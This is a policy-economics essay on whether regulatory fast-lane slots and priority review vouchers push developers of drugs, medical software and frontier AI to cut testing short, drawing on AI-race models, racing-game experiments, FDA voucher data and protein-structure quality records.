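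Better official screening can encourage or discourage rushed applications, depending on what the office gets better at detecting. Bobtcheff and colleagues consider a patent office that gets better at recognizing a good idea in a rough application, so that an extra month of polishing adds less to the chance of success. If inventors are also having ideas more often, they file sooner, and the applications can become so rough that more of them fail. An office that got better at spotting missing tests would presumably have the opposite effect, because an extra month of testing would add more to the chance of approval.

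The most attractive prizes may cause the most hurry. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) models scientists who choose which projects to enter. The model predicts that the most promising projects are the most rushed, because they draw the most competitors. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, both researchers take more time if the runner-up gets some reward, such as publication in a second-tier journal.

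Secrecy can also slow people down. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, in *Negative Results in Science*, consider two players investigating the same risky project, which is worth the same to both. If their findings are private, a player about to invest first has to consider that the other may be holding back because it found something bad. Both therefore gather more evidence and invest later than they would if findings were public. Two companies building on the same AI model could be in this position, because a fault in the model would affect them both.

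### Two developers and one slot

A small example shows how a slot, the cost of delay and the cost of a fault work together. Developer A tests for a months and developer B for b months. They compete for a slot worth V, and A wins it with chance

b / (a + b)

If they test for equally long, each has an even chance. If A tests for half as long as B, it wins two times out of three. This is Loury's formula for firms that take a and b months on average, because their success rates are then 1/a and 1/b. (Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a related contest over arrival dates for AI companies.)

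A serious fault survives A's testing with chance e^(−0.5a), so each month of tests removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk. A surviving fault costs the developer 100, and each month of delay costs it 1. All the numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. A's expected payoff is

V × b/(a + b) − 100e^(−0.5a) − a

A little more testing reduces the expected cost of a fault, but it also delays the launch and worsens the odds of winning the slot. When both developers test for the same time, t, and neither wants to change, these effects cancel:

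V/(4t) = 50e^(−0.5t) − 1

The left side is what the developer loses through lower odds of winning if it tests for another month. The right side is what it saves by having fewer faults, minus the cost of delay.

In the table, a fault costs society 500, including 100 that the developer bears. The last column is the expected cost of a fault in one product plus the cost of delay. It excludes any public benefit from the slot itself.

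| Case | Months of testing | Faults that survive | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slot (V = 0) | 7.8 | 2% | 18 |
| Slot worth 20 | 6.7 | 3.5% | 24 |
| Slot worth 100 | 3.75 | 15% | 80 |
| Best for society | 11.0 | 0.4% | 13 |

The small slot shortens testing by about a month and the large one by about four. The harm grows faster than the lost time, because the first months of testing catch the most faults and a large slot starts to cut into those months. With a slot worth 100, a fault is more than seven times as likely to survive testing as with no slot.

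Neither developer gains from this, because each still wins half the time, as it would if both had tested for 7.8 months. When the slot is worth 100, each loses about 19 to faults and delay instead of 10. Both would be better off agreeing to test for 7.8 months, but each would then be tempted to file a little before the other.

If the slot is worth more than about 135, no shared testing time is stable, because each developer would earn more by filing at once with no tests than by matching its rival's two or three months of testing. Real regulators would refuse an untested application, so the example is not much use for very large prizes.

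Even without a slot, the developer stops testing at 7.8 months when 11.0 would be best, because it bears only a fifth of the harm. With the small slot, the race causes about a quarter of the shortfall, so a regulator that abolished the slot would leave most of the shortfall in place. With the large slot, the race causes more than half of it.

The 11.0-month figure assumes that society loses no more from delay than the developer does. That assumption is wrong if patients are waiting for a useful product. If society's loss from delay were also five times the developer's, the developer's 7.8 months would be right for society, and only the slot would make testing too short.

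The incentive to rush depends on V multiplied by how much a month's delay changes the odds of getting a slot. While most slots in the FDA's TEMPO pilot are open, a month's delay barely changes those odds, so this product is close to zero and a company should test for about as long as it would have without the pilot.

### What would break the prediction?

An entry standard can keep the race from shortening testing. If the regulator refuses any application with less than eight months of proper testing, developers competing for either slot will test for eight months. The standard has to be stricter than what the developers would otherwise do. A three-month minimum would change nothing in the table. Officials also have to be able to tell eight months of serious tests from eight months of easy ones.

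The example also assumes that every month of testing delays filing by a month. A developer that can test its model while it builds the user interface may gain no time by cutting tests. It would do better to hire more programmers, and the race would then resemble Loury's, in which firms finish sooner by spending more. But testing and building can overlap only if the tests can start before the product is finished. If the developer keeps changing the model until the last week, the early results may no longer apply, and the important tests come at the end, when the pressure to file is greatest.

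A large lead also removes the pressure, if the leader knows about it. A developer whose only rival can't file for another year will not lose the slot by testing for one more month. The formula b/(a + b) doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that any extra testing lowers the developer's chance of winning. It fits best when competitors are close together or can't see each other's progress.

Liability can keep testing time long if the prize is small. If the developer had to pay the full 500 for a fault, it would test for 10.2 months even with a slot worth 20, and only 0.6 percent of faults would remain. With a slot worth 100, it would test for 8.3 months, so full liability would not cancel the effect of a large prize. A company also can't pay more than it has. A start-up with assets of 100 would lose only 100 from a fault that costs 500, so its testing time would return to the figures in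 the table.

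## What do models and experiments on AI races add?

In the patent-race models, a developer that skips tests endangers its own product and customers. Economists who model AI races usually assume that one badly built system could ruin everybody, including careful competitors. This gives an AI developer a reason to hold back that a drug company lacks, because losing to a careful rival is better than a disaster. But the developer bears only part of the harm that its haste may cause. None of these models includes a regulator's slot, though one could be added to most of them.

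### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

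In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. They call e "enmity." Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. These balance when

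s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to protect its lead, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by taking fewer precautions, and would do so unless the leader had already cut its own safety to Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1 and gives the chance of disaster.

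| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Shared interests make the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. But extra teams can make it safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

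We can model a fast-lane slot as a bonus v that the winner gets on top of its payoff of 1 if its AI works. Dividing every payoff by 1 + v gives back the original model with a higher enmity, (e + v)/(1 + v), so the slot makes teams behave as if they liked each other less. In the first row of the table, a bonus of 0.25 raises the risk from 0 to 17 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The bonus has no effect on teams whose enmity is already 1, because it raises what they could win and what they could lose in a disaster by the same proportion.

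All of that assumes that the winner loses its bonus if there is a disaster. If the winner keeps the bonus whatever happens, the same 0.25 raises the risk to 50 percent. Quicker review is partly a bonus that the winner keeps, since a company may have had months of extra sales by the time a fault is discovered. A regulator could more easily cancel the rest of a period of exclusivity.

The model fits frontier AI better than medical software. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so everyone suffers equally. Faulty software for reading heart scans harms the patients whose scans it reads but leaves the developer's competitor in business.

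### Can rivals hold each other back?

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time and react to each other. Each firm advances its capability at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability advances.

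In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is a constant λ, however far the leader is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. The firms can't sustain it if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth they get by racing together. If λ is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between these cutoffs, the firms may settle into either pattern. Both earn more if they both pace, but neither can bring this about if the other is determined to race.

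One of the paper's examples uses g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.9 allows both pacing and racing. At that risk, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing 0.345, in multiples of its initial profit rate. If a slot is offered to whichever firm breaks away first, a firm will take it when the slot is worth more than 0.055, about 14 percent of the value of pacing, even if its rival responds by racing forever. If the two firms could return to pacing afterward, they would race for less time, but a less valuable slot would be enough to trigger the race.

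A lasting advantage works differently, and its effect depends on whether the extra sales come from the rival. If a fast lane raised only α, from 2 to 3, the lower cutoff would rise to 1 and the firms could no longer sustain pacing. If the extra sales came at the rival's expense, so that β also rose by 1, the lower cutoff would stay at 0.5 and the firms could still sustain pacing, because each would have more to lose from a race as well as more to gain from getting ahead.

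Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress builds a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a related race and finds that when the danger is high and firms monitor each other imperfectly, stopping can become a war of attrition, with each firm waiting for the other to give in.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, being watched restrains firms, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams are safest when they know nothing. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, while a team in the older model that learns of a close competitor can only cut its own precautions. Publishing a regulator's list of applicants would therefore probably do more good early in development than in the last weeks before a deadline, when firms have little time to do anything except file sooner.

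### More competitors and bigger prizes

A fast lane may also change how many developers join the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more firms puts a larger share into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

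An extra prize for being first would presumably also lead developers to shift resources toward speed. But a fast lane can save a developer money, and in this model more resources per firm reduce the risk when the market is below the critical size. A lane that waives expensive paperwork for two or three developers might reduce the risk by leaving them more to spend on safety, while one that drew in a dozen start-ups could increase it.

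The effect of adding competitors depends on the model, though. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who push a dangerous activity toward an unknown threshold that threatens them all. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable. If this model applies, a regulator should worry more about the developer that wants a fast-lane slot most than about how attractive a slot is on average.

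Gan puts numbers on the race. Three labs in this model divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, with safety fixed at 5 percent. Faster research brings forward AI that outperforms human experts, but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. The answer is

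Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r the monthly discount rate. The commercial prize makes up a share π of everything at stake, and κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning it. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, a lab demands a reduction of 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. A common rule for all three would accept the delay for 0.25.

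In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. The gap in risk arises because labs compete for the prize and each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Removing the competition first cuts the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If labs already count their hazard in full, removing the competition closes the remaining 39 percent. Averaged over the two orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in a version of the model where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

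The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan didn't measure κ either, but chose it so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. Competition for the prize therefore accounts for any speed that the other forces in the model don't explain.

The model is more useful for seeing how labs respond when the prize changes. If the prize falls from 50 to 25 percent of the total, labs cut research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If the prize rises to 75 percent, research reaches its 95 percent ceiling and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

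A fast-lane slot would be much smaller than that. Suppose it is worth 1 percent of everything at stake. If a month's lead improves the odds of getting it by 8 percent, as for the main prize, the reduction a lab demands for a month's delay rises only from 8.25 to 8.32 points. But if each month's lead doubles the odds, the reduction rises to about 9.5 points. Labs in the model already put 75 percent of their computing power into research when they demand 8.9 points, so in the doubling case even this small slot would speed them up a lot.

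Even then, the labs in Gan's model only do research faster and never choose whether to run or skip a test. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) comes closer to modelling a fast-lane slot because it includes an intermediate prize, which affects the quality of the final system.

The models also differ on how much one careful developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calibration, when one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two only slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

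### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a racing game in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5.

Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

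Only winners, including players who tied, risked a setback at the end of the race that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who played unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

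Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent maximum, and a separate gambling task to predict who would play unsafe. Instead, players chose unsafe 56 percent of the time under both maximums, and the gambling task did not predict who would do so. The researchers added a 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Players in that group chose unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

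The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that researchers did not specify in advance. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were roughly twice as high when a rival had just made one. Players who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this link weakened once the analysis included the rival's behavior.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe moves, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe move. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the fullest specification and not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out the first-round choice. In the simpler specifications, the estimate had the opposite sign. The full model also implies that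 players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead.

Even the evidence that players respond to a rival is weaker than it looks. Two people in a pair share a history, so each may seem to react to the other when both are responding to how their race began. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs, the effects of a rival's unsafe move (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) just missed significance. The researchers warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

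#### Why this does not test a fast lane

The experiment varied the downside of taking risks but not the reward for being first. Every pair competed for 100 units, so the results don't show whether a larger prize, or no prize, would have changed how people played. There was also no regulator to turn away a careless player. The loser never suffered a setback, whereas a company that finishes second may still sell a badly tested product and suffer one. The players were individuals earning a few pounds, with no legal department and no reputation or future applications to protect.

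The payoffs allow a rough calculation of how a bigger prize should affect players' choices. It covers only players who are always safe or always unsafe. With a prize of B, two safe players each expect B/2 + 9 over nine rounds. If one switches to unsafe, that player expects (1 − p)(B + 21.6), where p is the maximum risk. With a prize of 100, switching lowers the player's expected payoff once p is above 51.5 percent. Doubling the prize lowers that threshold only to 50.8 percent, because the setback would take away the larger prize too.

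As in Armstrong's model, a fairly small bonus does much more damage if the winner keeps it after a setback. With a 60 percent maximum and the original prize, adding a slot worth 21 units on these terms is enough to make switching worthwhile.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game in groups of two to five, again for a prize of 100. The share of unsafe moves did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and models with similar totals reacted differently to their rivals. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the score, and giving them correct arithmetic could change how they played. Language models are not a good substitute for people in this game, let alone for companies.

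#### An experiment that would

A direct experiment would give each player a product with hidden faults and let the player choose how many tests to run before filing. Each test would take time and might find a fault, and players could pay for faster testing. A missed fault would penalize the player and reduce a donation to charity, so that someone outside the race bore real harm.

The researchers would then randomly assign pairs of applicants to different review rules. In one group, both applicants would get ordinary review, and in a second, both would get quick review. In a third, only the first of the pair to file would get quick review. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of competing for quick review from the effect of quick review itself. In a fourth group, the regulator could choose which of the two applicants got quick review by lottery, which would keep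 the scarcity but remove the reward for speed.

Further groups could vary the size of the slot, the entry standard and whether a player lost the slot when a fault emerged. The main outcomes would be the number of tests completed before filing and the number of faults that reached users. Filing dates alone wouldn't show whether players had cut corners, because players who paid for faster testing would also file early.

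A new experiment would need about 175 pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. The 2026 experiment had between 49 and 70 pairs in each. Researchers could start with online volunteers, then repeat the most important comparison with people who decide when real companies file.

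## Do priority review vouchers make developers hurry?

Since 2007, Congress has offered priority review vouchers to companies that win approval for drugs against certain neglected diseases. A voucher entitles a different drug to priority review, which has a six-month target. Vouchers are valuable, and a company does not normally have to finish first to receive one. Congress began with tropical diseases such as malaria, whose patients can rarely pay much. It added rare childhood diseases in 2012 and medical countermeasures (drugs against threats such as anthrax and nerve agents) in 2016.

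If the patent-race models are right, the vouchers should usually cause little rushing, but more when a program is about to expire. The program for childhood diseases has come close to expiring several times.

### How a company earns and uses a voucher

*Drug Development* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how companies get vouchers. A company requests one when it applies for approval of a qualifying drug. The drug must itself merit priority review, and the FDA can turn down the request if it has approved the active ingredient before. If the FDA approves the drug, it says in the approval letter whether the company gets a voucher.

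The company can attach the voucher to a later application for a drug against any disease, or sell it. The holder must give the FDA 90 days' notice and pay an extra fee (about $2.5 million in fiscal year 2019). The voucher brings a faster review, with a six-month target, but the FDA can still ask for more information and miss that target, or reject the drug. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD, 2024) reports that both have happened.

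By September 2019 the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers. Companies had used 16 of them, including 12 bought from other companies, so the time saved usually went to a different company and a different drug from the ones that had earned the voucher. Gosnell, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases*, found that small companies and nonprofits tend to sell their vouchers, while large companies use them. Gilead, for example, bought two for $125 million and $290 million and used them on HIV drugs that brought in $1.5 billion and $10.4 billion in 2022. Four months of sales at those rates come to about $500 million and $3.5 billion.

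Known voucher prices ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million before 2017, then settled at around $100 million. They rose again when it looked as if the childhood program might end for good. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* lists sales at $150 million and $160 million in 2025, and at $180 million to $205 million in early 2026. Congress had renewed the program by then, but prices stayed high. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to a $190 million sale of a voucher that the FDA had granted on September 28, 2026.

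The renewal became law on February 3, 2026. According to the FDA's *Rare Pediatric Disease Designation and Priority Review Voucher Programs* page, the agency can award vouchers for childhood diseases through September 30, 2029. The tropical program has no expiry date, and the countermeasure program was due to end in October 2023. (The FDA's national priority voucher, which a company cannot sell, is a separate pilot that the agency put on ice in November 2026, as Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*.)

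### Does it matter who finishes first?

Priority review vouchers usually do not make developers hurry, because every drug that meets the conditions can earn one, even if a competitor has already earned one for the same disease. By 2019 the FDA had awarded vouchers to two different drugs each for malaria, tuberculosis, smallpox, spinal muscular atrophy and Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

By a rough calculation, a voucher adds little to the ordinary pressure to finish. Suppose it is worth $200 million and the company discounts future income by 10 percent a year. Getting the voucher a month sooner is then worth about $1.7 million. But if skipping a month of tests lowered the chance of approval by one percentage point, the company would lose $2 million in expected voucher income. The drug's own sales may still be a reason to hurry, but that reason would exist without the voucher.

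Being first does matter when two companies want to register the same molecule, because the FDA can refuse a voucher for an active ingredient it has already approved. Benznidazole was already used to treat Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, when the disease became eligible for vouchers. Gosnell and colleagues describe the race to register the drug. Martin Shkreli of the struggling company KaloBios planned to buy rights to it, although the company had invested nothing in its development. Chemo Research won the approval and the voucher in 2017. Since doctors already knew the drug, the race is weak evidence of how companies would test a new one.

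The resale price could also reward speed. Several people GAO interviewed thought vouchers would lose value as more came onto the market, so a company might do better to sell early. But that drop in value depends on the total supply of vouchers, which a single rival changes only slightly.

A company that uses a voucher may well be racing a competitor. Three of the seven companies GAO contacted said they might use one to reach the market first. But a voucher lets a company that has fallen behind gain up to four months without cutting any tests. A company that has just paid $200 million for a voucher also has a good reason to get its application right. Murray Lumpkin, who worked at the FDA for 25 years, told Gosnell and colleagues that much or all of the benefit disappears if the drug needs more than one round of review.

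The voucher design protects less against dangers discovered after approval. Gosnell and colleagues describe five sales of tropical disease vouchers, at least four of them within a year of the award. If the drug turned out to be dangerous two years later, the seller would already have the money. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a bonus like this, which the winner keeps even after a disaster, encourages the most risk-taking. The safeguard is that the company must get the drug approved before it receives the voucher.

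### Faster progress through trials

Companies usually test a drug in people in three phases before they apply for approval. Phase I mainly checks safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in more patients.

*Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) compared drugs for rare childhood diseases, which can earn vouchers, with drugs for rare adult diseases, which can't. It found no change in the rate at which new childhood drugs started or completed trials. But after the program began, significantly more of the childhood drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II. The researchers did not see the same difference in later stages, according to a passage quoted in *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019).

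The blog Healthcare Economist reproduces some of their figures. Three years into Phase I, 68 percent of the eligible drugs had advanced, compared with 51 percent of the adult drugs. For Phase II, the shares were 36 and 27 percent, with wide and overlapping margins of error. These figures compare two groups of drugs rather than the same group before and after 2012, so differences between the diseases may explain some of the gap.

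The study can't rule out that companies got to Phase II sooner by testing less in Phase I, because it tracked when drugs moved on but not how many patients the trials included or how long researchers followed them. But other explanations are plausible. A company that hopes to earn $100 million from a voucher may raise money sooner, or keep going with a drug it would otherwise have shelved. Gosnell and colleagues report, citing an unnamed source at Janssen, that managers wanted to drop the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline after Phase II in favor of more profitable projects, and that its supporters kept it in development partly by pointing to the value of a voucher.

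A company that reaches Phase II also still has to get its drug through the remaining trials and the FDA's review to earn a voucher, and a problem it missed in Phase I could prevent that. If companies had been pushing badly tested drugs into Phase II, more drugs would probably have stalled there. The 36 percent figure shows no sign of this, although the sample is too small to be reassuring.

Vouchers can even help fund more testing. Medicines Development for Global Health, a nonprofit, raised $13 million on the prospect of a voucher to develop the veterinary drug moxidectin as a treatment for river blindness. After the FDA approved the treatment, the World Health Organization's quality program unexpectedly required extensive further trials. The sale of the voucher helped pay for them.

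### Do vouchers lead to new drugs?

GAO's first report on the childhood program, *Rare Diseases* (2016), concluded that it was too early to tell. Companies were already developing all six winning drugs before the program existed. The FDA opposed renewing the program at the time. It complained that companies could "purchase" a priority review at the expense of the agency's other public health work, in comments quoted in *GAO Issues Report on Pediatric Voucher Program, Findings Inconclusive* (Varond, 2016).

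By 2020, GAO had found one study of each program's effects, and only the study by Hwang and colleagues reported any effect. In the tropical program, Jain and colleagues counted 32 new products that entered Phase I from 2000 to 2007 and 34 from 2008 to 2014, but tropical products' share of all new products fell from 1.9 to 1.5 percent. In the countermeasure program, 25 of 26 products in trials already had public support of some kind.

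Later research on tropical diseases is inconclusive. Gosnell and colleagues reviewed four studies, including Kerr and colleagues' *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* (2018), which found a statistically significant increase in new projects. Aerts and colleagues (2022) compared trial registries more carefully and found no significant effect. The Gates Foundation's spending on the same diseases grew at about the same time, and neither study adjusted for it. Gosnell and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

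The companies are more positive. All seven that GAO contacted said vouchers had influenced their decisions, and one called the vouchers pivotal. The companies have an obvious interest in keeping the program, but they also know why they made those decisions. Patient groups mostly agree. NORD's *Impact of the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2024) reports a "tangible impact" on patients and calls on Congress to renew the program. The FDA has since changed its mind and now wants the rare pediatric disease program to be permanent.

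Ian Liu, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, would rather have let the voucher program expire. Liu and colleagues found that drugs that earned these vouchers brought in an average of $363 million in their first year, so some of their makers may not have needed the extra reward. They also found that of the 13 drugs with a rating on which companies had used the vouchers, nine offered little added benefit over existing treatments, as Craven (2024) reports in *Study*.

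#### Vouchers for drugs that patients already had

Some companies earned vouchers with very little new research. A drug can qualify even if patients in other countries already take it, provided the FDA has not approved its active ingredient before. Novartis won the first voucher in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria drug that had been sold elsewhere since 1999.

The best-known case is Impavido, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. A World Health Organization program and the company Asta Medica developed it in the 1990s, and India approved it in 2002. Paladin Labs registered it in the United States in 2014 and received a voucher. Knight Therapeutics, a company founded by Paladin's chief executive, took over the voucher and sold it for $125 million. Two medical charities, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and Médecins Sans Frontières, complained that Paladin had paid for very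 little of the research.

In these cases the voucher rewarded companies for filing an application rather than for new testing. This doesn't necessarily encourage thin testing, because a drug used abroad for ten years may have a better-known safety record than a new one. According to GAO, an application in the tropical program must now include at least one new clinical study that was essential to the approval and that the company ran or sponsored. Gosnell and colleagues doubt the problem will continue, because companies have probably run out of old drugs to register.

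### The rush before the deadline

An expiry date can make delay much more expensive. Suppose a month's delay reduces the chance of meeting the deadline by 20 percentage points. If the voucher is worth $200 million, that delay costs the company an expected $40 million, compared with $1.7 million if there were no deadline.

The childhood program was due to start closing on September 30, 2020. To stay eligible, a drug needed an FDA designation by that date and approval by September 30, 2022. A designation confirms that a drug is for a rare childhood disease. To get one, the company has to supply data that support how it thinks the drug works, but the data can come from animals or cells in a dish.

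Mease, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the first ten years*, counted the designations in an internal FDA database. The agency granted 569 from 2013 through 2022, including 241 (42 percent) in 2020. They describe this as a nearly fivefold increase, but it was more than six times the average for the other nine years, about 36. Congress extended the program in December 2020.

Mease and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, believe the designation deadline caused the surge. The program had also been due to expire in 2016, but the law then set no designation deadline, and there was no surge. The program was much smaller then, so the comparison isn't perfect. But requests seem to have spiked again before the next designation deadline, in September 2024, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Rare Pediatric Voucher Program Faces Tight Deadline For Reauthorization*.

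This is strong evidence that companies respond to deadlines, but they only brought forward paperwork. A designation doesn't allow a company to sell the drug, which still has to go through the same trials. The requests didn't obviously get weaker either. Over the decade, 38 percent relied on clinical data and 54 percent on animal studies, and Mease and colleagues found that the clinical share stayed fairly stable. The number of drugs that earned vouchers rose only from three in 2019 to seven in 2020, then fell to six in 2021 and four in 2022.

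The contrast with Hwang and colleagues' result makes sense. Starting a new drug program can commit a company to a decade of work and enormous costs, and a voucher doesn't seem to have persuaded many companies to do it. Asking for a designation a year early takes very little money or effort. Cutting a trial short is somewhere in between, because it saves time now but may lead the regulator to reject the drug.

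#### A deadline for approval

A deadline for approval puts more pressure on the trials than a deadline for designation. Before Congress renewed the program, companies faced an approval deadline in September 2026. The six-month review clock for a new drug starts 60 days after the company submits its application, so a company had to submit by about the end of January to expect a decision in time.

Snow and Valentine (2026), two lawyers who advise drug companies, write in *Enough Will They-Won’t They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs* that some companies submitted certain applications faster, "perhaps without the degree of prior FDA interaction" that would be typical. Talks with the FDA help settle how much evidence is enough for a rare disease, where there may be few patients to study. A company that skips them could easily file too early.

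Snow and Valentine don't say how many applications they mean, or whether any company ran fewer tests. They also favor a permanent program, as do many of the companies they advise. Still, their account is the closest thing to direct evidence that a voucher deadline affected the quality of applications.

No study appears to have compared the quality of trials near an expiry date with trials at other times. Researchers could compare drugs for childhood diseases submitted in the months before the renewal with those submitted afterward, using drugs for tropical diseases, which had no deadline, as a control group. They would look at the number of patients in the trials, the length of follow-up, the number of meetings with the FDA before filing and the number of applications the agency turned down. There are only a handful of such drugs each year, so they could detect only a large effect.

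The deadline also seems to have hurt companies that were far from filing. Snow and Valentine saw clients struggle to raise money as September 2026 approached, because investors could no longer count on a voucher. A drug in early trials could not meet the deadline even if its developer hurried.

The current law sets no separate date for designations, so another surge of paperwork in 2029 is less likely. The companies under pressure to hurry will be those whose last trials are due to finish shortly after January 2029, too late to expect a decision by September 30. How many of them rush may depend on whether they expect Congress to renew the program again.

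## Do prizes for finishing first lower the quality of the work?

Priority review vouchers are weak evidence about racing because a company can usually earn one even if a competitor already has. Contests in which a rival's success takes away much of the reward are better evidence. Two scientific teams pursuing the same discovery are in such a contest, and in structural biology a public archive records the quality of each team's work.

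### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other researchers use to study diseases and design drugs. A common method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Journals require scientists to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive. Hill and Stein used the archive to test their prediction that scientists rush the most promising projects the most.

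They built an index of quality from three measures, none of which depends on a reviewer's opinion or the lab's fame. Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data. R-free is how badly the model fits the roughly one-tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The last measure counts places where the protein's backbone bends at angles that real proteins rarely adopt.

Competition was harder to measure because a scientist's fear of a rival leaves no record. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each project's potential, meaning how often other papers were likely to cite the structure. They based the estimates on facts a scientist would know in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. As they expected, projects with more potential attracted more rivals. A project at the 90th percentile of potential had about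 a 10 percent chance of ending in a close race between two teams, compared with 6 percent for one at the 10th percentile.

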